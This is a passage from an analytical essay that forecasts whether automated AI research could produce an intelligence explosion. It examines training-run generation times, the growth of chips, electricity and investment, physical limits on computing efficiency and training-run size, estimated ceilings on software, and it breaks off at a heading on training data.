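Retraining does not have to stop acceleration, because better algorithms can shorten training runs. Suppose a run takes 100 days and each new generation of algorithms is twice as efficient as the last. A company could keep the run at 100 days and use the whole gain to train a more capable model, or train an equally capable model in 50 days. It could also split the gain, making each run about 29 per cent shorter while raising effective training compute by about 41 per cent. After ten generations, a run would take about three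 days and use 32 times the original effective compute. The ten runs before it would have taken about 11 months in total.

If those improvements could continue forever, all the runs together would take about 341 days, which would satisfy Ord's condition on round length. But the example leaves out time for research, testing and any human review. It also assumes that runs can keep getting shorter, whereas Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually.

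Davidson also simulated the delay. His spreadsheet model gave these results for different lengths of the first training run:

| First training run | Effect of retraining on the length of the explosion | Length of the explosion, except with very extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | about three times as long | more than 10 months |
| 30 days | about twice as long | more than 7 months |

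These delays are longer than the ones in his mathematical analysis, where training runs gradually get shorter as the explosion approaches and are already very short when it begins. Since current runs can take three months or more, the 100-day simulation is closer to present practice, unless companies shorten their runs well before AI systems take over the research. A delay of that size would matter a great deal to anyone trying to prepare, but it wouldn't remove the feedback.

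Companies can also avoid some retraining from scratch by repeatedly training a finished model further or by changing the software around it. Forethought considers such workarounds good enough to make a runaway loop possible. Chan and colleagues are less sure how much these workarounds can achieve, and say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress. If each improvement to an existing model brings less than the last, the company will eventually need a new training run to keep making progress.

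Release dates are a poor guide to the current generation time, because two models released a few weeks apart may share most of their training, and the earlier one may have contributed little to the later one. The generation time is how long a company takes to turn an improvement in its AI researchers into better AI researchers, and measuring it requires the company's internal records. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

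### Why early measurements can't settle the question

Even accurate reports wouldn't show whether growth would become infinite, because Ord's conditions concern the whole infinite series of rounds and measurements can cover only a finite part of it. In Solomonoff's example, the loop with a three-month minimum is identical to the one without it for the first 3.75 years. Three months later, the loop with the minimum is at 32 and the other is infinite.

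Noise also makes it harder to tell which side of the borderline a loop is on. Suppose the first round takes 100 days. If round n takes 100/n days, the tenth round takes 10 days and the loop can never complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time. If round n takes 100/n^1.01 days, the tenth takes about 9.8 days and the loop can do so. That difference of a few hours would be easy to miss, and real data on AI capability are much less precise than that.

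Ord still regards some measurements as useful evidence. If a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up progress by more than 1 per cent, this is evidence for an explosion, and a smaller response is evidence against it. He also recommends tracking whether that response is getting stronger or weaker, and how quickly and how far generation times could fall. For example, if engineers knew that no useful training run could take less than a week, they would have reason to expect that rounds will stop getting shorter, which they couldn't infer from a growth curve alone.

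## How fast can the supply of chips, electricity and money grow?

AI companies have always had a growing stock of chips with which to improve their models. Each generation of models has had several times as much computing power as the last, for experiments as well as for the final training run. The software-only loop benefits from this growth but does not produce it. If the growth slows, AI researchers will have to find more software improvements to keep progress at its old pace.

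### How fast is computing power growing?

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a range of four to six. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the trend held in 2026.

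An earlier estimate by Epoch AI found that the world's total stock of AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold for the latest year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

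If sales grow 2.5-fold every year, the chips sold in the past 12 months make up about 60 per cent of all those sold so far. If sales then stopped growing and companies kept their old chips running, the total would still rise by 60 per cent in the first year, 38 per cent in the second and 27 per cent in the third. Computing power would keep growing for years, but much more slowly than AI companies are used to.

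The leading companies can outgrow the rest of the world for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, reaching the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power. If two companies start with 20 per cent and their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 per cent within five. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips.

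### Chips

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory, and a process called advanced packaging joins them. A shortage of any one of the three leaves the others idle.

Supply can still jump when the factories and designs are ready. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Each chip was also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. One supplier's growth in one quarter is weak evidence of how long the industry can keep growing.

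Factories are slower to expand. Making advanced processors requires lithography machines, which print the circuits, and most of the latest ones come from the Dutch company ASML. Epoch AI estimates that delivery takes 12 to 18 months. With installation and the time it takes for most chips to come out working, upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, and building a new one takes four to five. TSMC, which makes most advanced processors, expected construction alone to take about three years in Arizona, and permits and other preparations can add more time.

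A speculative forum post, *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, argues that lithography machines and skilled workers will limit the growth of computing power from about 2028. Transistors no longer shrink much, so new chips can't fit much more computing power into the same area. Newer manufacturing processes also need more machine time per silicon wafer. On this view, the computing power that factories add each year can't grow much faster than the number of lithography machines.

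The post also predicts a sharper slowdown from about 2032, as companies retire old chips. If production stopped growing in 2028 and every chip lasted four years, for example, then from 2032 each year's new chips would only replace the ones being retired, and the total in use would stop rising. One reply says that manufacturers ran short of factory space in 2026 and 2027 and won't make the same mistake for 2028 and 2029. The post's explanation of the slowdown is more useful than its dates, which depend on how many machines the industry orders.

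### Electricity

The world's AI chips and the equipment around them draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* found that the chips alone would draw more than 10 gigawatts.

Chips are becoming more efficient, so electricity use grows more slowly than computing power. Epoch AI reports that since mid-2024 the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months, while the record computing capacity has doubled every seven. Those rates are about 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold a year, so each watt supports about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving at that rate, electricity use will rise about 1.75-fold a year, or more than ninefold in four years. Physics partly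 determines how long efficiency can keep improving.

Individual companies plan to grow faster than that. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year.

Building the power supply can take longer than building the data centre. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, which needs about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Epoch AI says one to two years is more typical at that scale, while the largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build. Meta expects its Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four or five years.

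A site that already has a large grid connection and permits is therefore worth much more to an AI company than an empty field. Anthropic's suppliers worked around the shortage by using five sites from several developers. The sites range from 168 to 430 megawatts and total 1.43 gigawatts. No single developer had to secure all that power, and work could go ahead at several sites at once. But a large single site makes it easier to train more capable models.

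Local opposition can also stop projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to at least 20 US data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of what the industry was on course to spend worldwide in 2026 alone, so cancellations have probably had little effect on total spending so far. They matter more if they rule out sites that already had power.

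### Money

One gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in The Information. The same article cites a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would take close to $7 trillion of investment.

Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of GDP. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The group would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to pay for further growth.

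Demand has kept up with this spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic couldn't add servers fast enough, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. The hourly rental price of AI chips rose about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May.

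Lenders have funded more capacity before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt financing a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion is for Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for the five data-centre sites, with a similar guarantee from Google.

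The guarantees make borrowing cheaper. Most of the lenders with Broadcom's protection accepted 5.75 per cent interest, while those without it, who are also repaid last, wanted 8.5 per cent. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading companies. The Information called capital the main bottleneck in an article about a panel of executives from the cloud providers Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Both may be right, since few borrowers have suppliers as rich as Google and Broadcom to guarantee their debts.

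Over a longer period, the limit is the size of the economy. The computing power that AI chips provide for the same money has grown by about 30 per cent a year, so a company has to roughly triple its spending each year to buy four times as much computing power as the year before. The table starts with AI investment at 1 per cent of world output and assumes, for simplicity, that output stays the same.

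| Yearly growth in spending | Growth in computing power bought | Share of world output after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3-fold | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.7-fold, the recent rate at the largest cloud companies | 2.2-fold | 1.7% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| 2-fold | 2.6-fold | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| 3.1-fold | 4-fold | 3.1% | 9.5% | 29% | 90% |

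Ordinary economic growth of a few per cent a year would hardly change these figures. If the whole industry had to match OpenAI's recent fourfold growth, it would need most of the world's output within four years. Cunningham and colleagues call this the risk that AI companies "run out of GDP". Such growth could continue for long only if AI made the economy grow far faster than it does now. Epoch AI points out that slower growth in spending wouldn't suddenly halt AI progress, because companies would still be adding chips and could keep doing research with the ones they had.

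### Longer waits for larger projects

Limits on chips, power and money may slow growth well before supplies run out. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that bigger expansions take longer because each increase in scale requires something slower to build.

| A company's investment in computing power | What it has to wait for | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about 6 months |
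| $3 billion | a new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | an upgraded chip factory | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build it. Investors also don't know what more powerful models will earn, so they will probably pay for a smaller expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Longer construction times therefore delay these decisions too.

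The delays accumulate. Suppose a company has $15 billion worth of computing power, as OpenAI did in 2025, and each expansion multiplies it by 2.2. At one expansion a year, it reaches $1 trillion in a little over five years. A tenfold increase takes about three expansions, so Epoch AI's estimate implies that each expansion takes about four months longer than the last. The first five then take 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 months, and the company reaches $1 trillion after about nine years. Epoch AI gets a similar result, with the trillion-dollar cluster delayed from around 2030 to around 2035.

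The size of the delay is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch AI estimates a delay of eight months per tenfold increase and says that four months is plausible. In the example, an eight-month delay would shorten the time to reach $1 trillion to about eight years, and a four-month delay would shorten it to under seven.

OpenAI's spending hasn't slowed so far. It grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, and OpenAI then planned to triple it in 2026. Anthropic's lenders also committed much of their money before its revenue jumped, rather than waiting for each stage to pay off. But both companies were still increasing their share of the world's chips, which they can't do indefinitely, so the growth of total computing power is a better test. That growth has slowed since 2023, as the argument predicts, but it was unusually fast in 2023 and has been fairly steady since 2024.

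### What a slowdown would do to progress

The table shows roughly how many ECI points training compute and algorithms would add in a year. It uses the higher estimate of the ECI's slope, 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute.

| Yearly growth | Points from compute | Points from algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 10.5 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| Compute 2-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 4.5 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
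| Compute 2-fold, algorithms 1.6-fold | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| Compute 2-fold, algorithms 7.5-fold | 4.5 | 13.1 | 17.6 |

If the growth of training compute falls from fivefold to twofold a year, progress on the ECI slows by about a third, as long as algorithms keep improving at the same rate. But researchers also need compute for experiments, so the third row assumes that algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth. Progress on the ECI then falls by more than half. To make up for the missing chips, AI researchers would have to raise algorithmic efficiency 7.5-fold a year instead of threefold, as the last row shows. A lower slope would reduce all the point values by the same proportion, so the fraction lost wouldn't change.

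Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made a similar calculation for METR's time horizon. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithmic progress follows the Jones equation, with compute for experiments as the only input. Since the horizon and OpenAI's research and training compute had both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they concluded that the two growth rates are proportional:

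growth rate of the horizon = η × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here η (eta) is the elasticity of the horizon to training compute when algorithms stay the same, and r is the return to research. Extra compute appears twice because it allows larger training runs and produces better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimated η at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute would make the horizon only about 2.8 times as long. With r at about 0.95, a value they took from other work, the horizon grows almost as fast as compute once better algorithms are included. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

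To check the formula, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. They don't regard the evidence as decisive, because the trend levelled off slightly at the top and they tested only two families.

They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems would reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. Reaching 80 per cent on the same tasks would be delayed by seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If returns to compute are also falling, as the levelling-off may suggest, the delay in reaching 50 per cent even on week-long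 tasks grows from two years to seven.

The forecast doesn't show whether AI systems doing research could make up for slower growth in compute, because the model assumes that they can't. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving the growth of compute slowed the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50, but they didn't model AI systems replacing those researchers. Their starting trend, a horizon that doubles every seven months, may also be out of date, since Anthropic's figures of four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours two years later imply a doubling about every three months. If the growth of compute didn't speed up to match, something else must have contributed, and the horizon's growth is no longer proportional to that of compute.

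### Can AI loosen these limits?

The slower feedback loops, through chip design, factories and revenue, could ease these limits by adding to the supply of computing power.

Better chip designs take time to have their full effect because older chips stay in use. Suppose the world's computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, and an AI system finds a design that doubles the performance of every new chip. Even if factories could switch to it overnight, total computing power a year later would be 4 times its starting level instead of 2.5 times, which is only 60 per cent higher.

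The loop through money could be strong enough to change the overall result. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, developed a general theory of how such loops combine, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. They add up the strengths of three loops:

- Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems find still better algorithms.
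- More capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more training compute and data and so makes AI more capable again.
- Higher output also pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, which lead to better algorithms.

Progress accelerates without outside help if the combined strength of the loops is above 1. For example, loops with made-up strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would each be too weak alone, but together they come to 1.1. Software progress that would fade on a fixed stock of chips could therefore keep accelerating if the revenue from it paid for more chips.

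ECI rises by a measured 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, so 1 per cent more compute adds about 0.065 points. The second loop, which runs through training compute, could therefore sustain acceleration without the others only if each extra point raised the money available for chips by about 15 per cent.

A single company might pass this test. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, which would be enough if its models gained fewer than about ten points in that time. But better models may have caused only part of the increase, since customers were still learning what the existing ones could do. And when one company buys more chips, fewer are left for its competitors until chip factories expand.

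The economy as a whole is far from passing this test. If each point raised economic output by 15 per cent, the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 would have raised it more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

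Even a strong economic loop would be slow. A better algorithm can help AI researchers as soon as they install it, but money buys more computing power only after a company has built a data centre, a power plant or a chip factory. If each round of investment takes two years and doubles the supply of chips, a thousandfold increase takes ten rounds, or 20 years. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their numerical estimate, partly because they expect the larger ones to be slower.

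AI could shorten the rounds by planning projects better or by controlling construction robots. Epoch AI thinks this is possible but very speculative, and doesn't expect waits to shrink enough to prevent a slowdown. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* sketches a possible timeline for a loop through robots. In its scenario, AI systems able to run their own development arrive between 2028 and 2032 and make robots widely useful two or three years later. Industry then needs another three to five years to convert to building them. If the robots can then double their own industry every year, computing power rises a thousandfold by some time between 2044 and 2050.

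Each step in that timeline is a guess. One person argued in reply that investors would start mass-producing robots before they were profitable, as they did with AI data centres, which would bring the dates forward. The author also treats the timeline as an upper limit, assuming nobody finds a much better way to build AI in the meantime. He or she gives a 50 per cent chance that AI takes off by 2032, before the robots would matter.

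## How far are today's computers from the limits set by physics?

New factories and power plants make it possible to run more chips, but only better chips can do more computing per unit of electricity. Physics limits how far chips can improve, and communication delays limit how many can usefully work on one training run. Software improvements must have a limit too, since no program will ever give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert.

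### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. Resetting a bit to 0 destroys any trace of whether it was 0 or 1 before, and the laws of thermodynamics require the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the bit loses. The minimum heat per erased bit is:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, or about 27°C, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

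Nvidia's H100 can do about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, so the H100's distance from it depends on how many bits each operation erases. Turning two 16-bit numbers into one must erase at least 16 bits, which puts the H100 about 16 million times above the minimum. But real circuits also erase intermediate results. A 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800 transistors, and if each of them erases one bit per operation, the H100 is only about 52,000 times above the minimum.

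### Why conventional chips will stop sooner

Heat in the chip would keep randomly flipping a bit stored with only Landauer's minimum energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, and today's transistors lose nearly all of it as heat each time they switch.

Moving data takes even more energy. Fetching one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80, while the arithmetic itself takes about 0.15. This is practical only because chips use each number many times after fetching it.

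Even the short wires between transistors use a lot of energy, because the chip has to charge them like tiny batteries:

energy per wire = capacitance per metre × length × voltage²

With typical current values (200 picofarads per metre, 240 nanometres and 0.7 volts), charging a wire once takes about 8,000 times Landauer's minimum energy. The capacitance hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Spreading the wires out would lower it, but signals would have further to travel, and at the H100's clock speed even light covers only 16 centimetres per cycle. Halving the voltage would cut the energy to a quarter. In theory transistors can switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues doubt that a practical chip could go below about 0.1 volts, because too much current would leak and too many errors would occur.

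Smaller transistors would shorten the wires. In an industry roadmap, the spacing between transistors falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, though according to more fundamental arguments they could be much smaller. Heat also makes it hard to pack them closely. An H100 chip already gives off up to 700 watts from about eight square centimetres of silicon. Stacking several such layers would shorten the distances between transistors, but it would multiply the heat without adding much surface for cooling.

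Ho and colleagues ran a simulation that combined ranges for the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the short wires between them. Their central estimate is that conventional chips can become about 207 times as efficient as the H100. They left out cooling and the longer wires to main memory, so the practical limit may be lower.

| | Joules per 16-bit operation | Improvement on the H100 | Doublings |
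|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | | |
| Conventional chips, central estimate | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 207-fold | 7.7 |
| Landauer's limit, 4,800 erasures | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 52,000-fold | 16 |
| Landauer's limit, 16 erasures | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 16 million-fold | 24 |

The central estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, so the range is roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Newer chips have also already achieved part of this gain. If efficiency has improved 1.4-fold a year since 2023, a gain of about 75-fold remained by late 2026, or a little over six doublings.

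The estimate excludes optical computing, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible logic, which recovers energy instead of turning it into heat. Reversible logic could in principle go below Landauer's limit because it avoids erasing bits, but it would need very different circuits.

A limit on energy efficiency limits how cheap computing can get, but not total computing power, because companies can still build more chips. In 2023 an H100 chip cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free, computing would be 11 times cheaper. If they also became 207 times as efficient, it would be about 2,300 times cheaper, and any further fall would have to come from cheaper electricity.

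### How large can one training run be?

Companies train large models by dividing the calculations among many thousands of chips. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how far the work can be divided before the chips spend too much time waiting for data.

The first problem is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte. To stay busy, it has to multiply blocks of numbers with at least about 900 rows and 900 columns, so that it uses each number enough times. Spreading the same model over more chips gives each chip a smaller block, and below that size the processor sits idle while it waits for data. Hennessy (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that doing many calculations in parallel can hide delays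 in reaching memory but can't overcome limited bandwidth. The chips also have to exchange results, and splitting the work more finely gives each chip more to send and receive.

The second problem is delay, because a model's layers have to run in order and each training step has to wait for the one before it. Even a tiny multiplication took at least 4.5 microseconds on the chip that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tested, and combining results across eight chips takes about 10 more. If a training step involves 1,000 such operations in sequence, at 15 microseconds each, it takes at least 15 milliseconds. At most about 520 million steps then fit into three months, however many chips the company buys.

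Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that, in a three-month training run on roughly current technology, chips start to lose efficiency above about 10^28 operations, and that runs above about 10^31 are impossible. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which reports the same research, puts these limits at 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^31. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 20 times below 10^28 and 20,000 times below 10^31. If compute grows fivefold a year, training runs would pass 10^28 less than two years after Grok 4 and reach 10^31 after about six.

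Electricity and chips would probably run short before then. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that by 2030 a single large site could support training runs of up to 3 × 10^29 operations, and a network of sites across the United States could support up to 2 × 10^30.

The thresholds could also move. In a simplified version of the calculation, the largest run that keeps its chips busy depends on the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates), the number of layers and the length of the run:

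largest efficient run ∝ (batch size × training time / number of layers)²

If a model can learn equally well from batches twice as large, the limit rises fourfold. Wider models with fewer layers would also raise the limit. Nobody knows how far either change can go before the model learns less from each operation. Better connections between chips might raise the limit by another factor of 100.

Shorter training runs would speed up the feedback loop, but they also lower the limit. Cutting a run from 90 days to nine lowers the limit 100-fold, from 10^28 to 10^26 operations, while the amount of work the same chips can do falls only 10-fold. A cluster that does 5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days would hit the limit if its runs were cut to about four and a half days. Shortening runs further would leave more and more of the chips idle. Small experiments and copies of finished models wouldn't have this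 problem, because they can run separately.

### What the brain shows

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 30 years it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, as much as an H100 running at full power uses in about ten months. A reply to the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* uses a similar calculation to argue that a brilliant mind can learn everything it knows using very little energy, so physics doesn't rule out doing the same by other means.

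Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, equates a human lifetime of learning with about 10^24 operations. Dividing that by the brain's energy use gives roughly 50 trillion operations per joule, 38 times the H100's efficiency. That would be well within Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit, so conventional chips could eventually match it.

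Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI system able to automate all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train. Training it on H100s at their best efficiency would use about two billion kilowatt-hours, or 380,000 times as much energy as the brain uses. On these figures, better hardware could close only a factor of 38 of this gap, and the remaining factor of 10,000 would have to come from learning with fewer operations.

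That division is very uncertain, because the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic and nobody knows how to convert its activity into operations. If the true equivalent were 10^26 operations, the brain would be 3,800 times as efficient as an H100, which is beyond the central limit for conventional chips. The gap in learning would then be only 100-fold. The energy figure also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain's starting design. So the brain shows that expert ability is possible on 20 watts, but not that silicon can achieve it or that AI researchers could find out how.

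The brain isn't an upper limit either, because a data centre can draw millions of times as much power. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that humans have reached the physical limits of intelligence, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support a fetus with a larger brain. That may explain why brains stopped growing, but it doesn't apply to computers.

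### How much better could software get?

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 after AI has taken over all AI research. They first allow a factor of 100 to a million for AI training to become as efficient as human learning. They then list ways in which learning could become more efficient than it is in people:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
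|---|---|
| Far more training data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Direct sharing of information between copies | 3 to 10 |

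Multiplying these gains gives a total of about 10^4 to 10^14. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap.

Most of the entries are guesses, and the first applies a scaling law for language models to the brain, which may learn quite differently. The total is also far beyond anything on record. The 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 covers less than half of even the smallest estimate on a logarithmic scale. Forethought calls the distance to the ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty". If 10^24 operations is roughly right, the brain comparison gives some reason to think the ceiling isn't close, but there is little evidence for the range above human learning.

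### Is hardware progress nearly over?

Dettmers, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the useful limits are much closer. He argues that the performance of graphics processors relative to their cost peaked around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory and less precise numbers. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic made chips much faster, but there are few bits left to remove. He expects improvements in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027, and said in December 2025 that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

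Dan Fu, who works at the University of California, San Diego, and at Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' theoretical computing power, and that running finished models often uses less than 10 per cent. He adds that current models lag behind the available hardware, because companies trained them on older chips and the results from the largest new clusters have yet to appear. Nvidia also reported in July 2026 that two clusters built from identical systems can differ materially in training speed.

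Fu's figures leave room for only a few doublings. Going from 20 per cent to 100 would be a fivefold gain, or 2.3 doublings, and real systems would fall short of that. Running models at 5 per cent leaves room for at most a 20-fold gain, or 4.3 doublings. These gains can also be made only once, though AI could deliver them quickly. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents could already help write kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well a chip's power is used.

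Dettmers is right that less precise numbers can't keep making chips faster, but his claim that processors have stopped improving is too strong. The computing power AI chips provide per dollar has grown by about 30 per cent a year, even if one-off features explain part of that. Ho and colleagues' 207-fold estimate also compares chips at the same precision, so it doesn't count gains from using fewer bits. Dettmers could still be right that further gains will be too expensive to be worth making, but that depends on engineering and cost rather than physical limits.

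He also argues that superintelligent AI wouldn't help, because steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Much of the evidence on scaling and research fits that pattern, but a feedback loop could supply such growth by adding AI researchers. So his conclusion also depends on his view that the transformer is already close to physically optimal, which he supports with a general argument but no measurement. If Davidson and Houlden are even roughly right about learning efficiency, most of the possible improvement is still to come.

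### How many doublings are left?

| Limit | Room for improvement | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Using existing chips fully in training | up to 5-fold | 2.3 |
| Training-run size before chips lose efficiency, from Grok 4 | 20-fold | 4 |
| Energy efficiency of conventional chips, from the H100 | 40 to 1,000-fold | 5 to 10 |
| Largest possible three-month run, from Grok 4 | 20,000-fold | 14 |
| Software, after AI research is fully automated | 10^6 to 10^16-fold | 20 to 53 |

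At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, conventional chips would take about 21 years to go through the 7.7 doublings that remain under the central estimate. If AI made chip research ten times faster, they would take about two years. Chips could therefore reach even a distant limit soon if the loop works well, but the loop would already have brought large gains by then.

The software-only loop doesn't need better chips, so its main limit is the ceiling on software. That ceiling could end acceleration long before software reaches it. Davidson and Houlden assume that the return to research, r, falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Their median starting value for r is 1.2, after allowing for scarce experiments, so r would drop below 1 and progress would start to slow after only a sixth of the doublings. Software would have improved between 10-fold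 and about 460-fold by then, depending on where the ceiling is. If r started at 3.6, the top of their range, progress would keep accelerating for 72 per cent of the doublings, through a gain of at least 20,000-fold.

Slower progress could still be very fast, because full automation would give it a large initial boost, which Davidson and Houlden put at eightfold in their median case. Even with the ceiling included, their simulations give about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten years' worth.

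## Could AI run short of data to learn from?

The largest gain on Davidson and Houlden's list came from giving a brain-sized network far more training data, so it depends on that data existing. People wrote most of the text that language models have learned from, and they don't produce more of it when AI companies buy more chips.

Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times the text. If all of Grok 4's training compute had gone into pre-training under this rule, the model would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. Roughly half of such a model's loss above the lowest achievable level comes from limited text, so making the model infinitely large without adding text would remove only the other half.

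### How much text is there?

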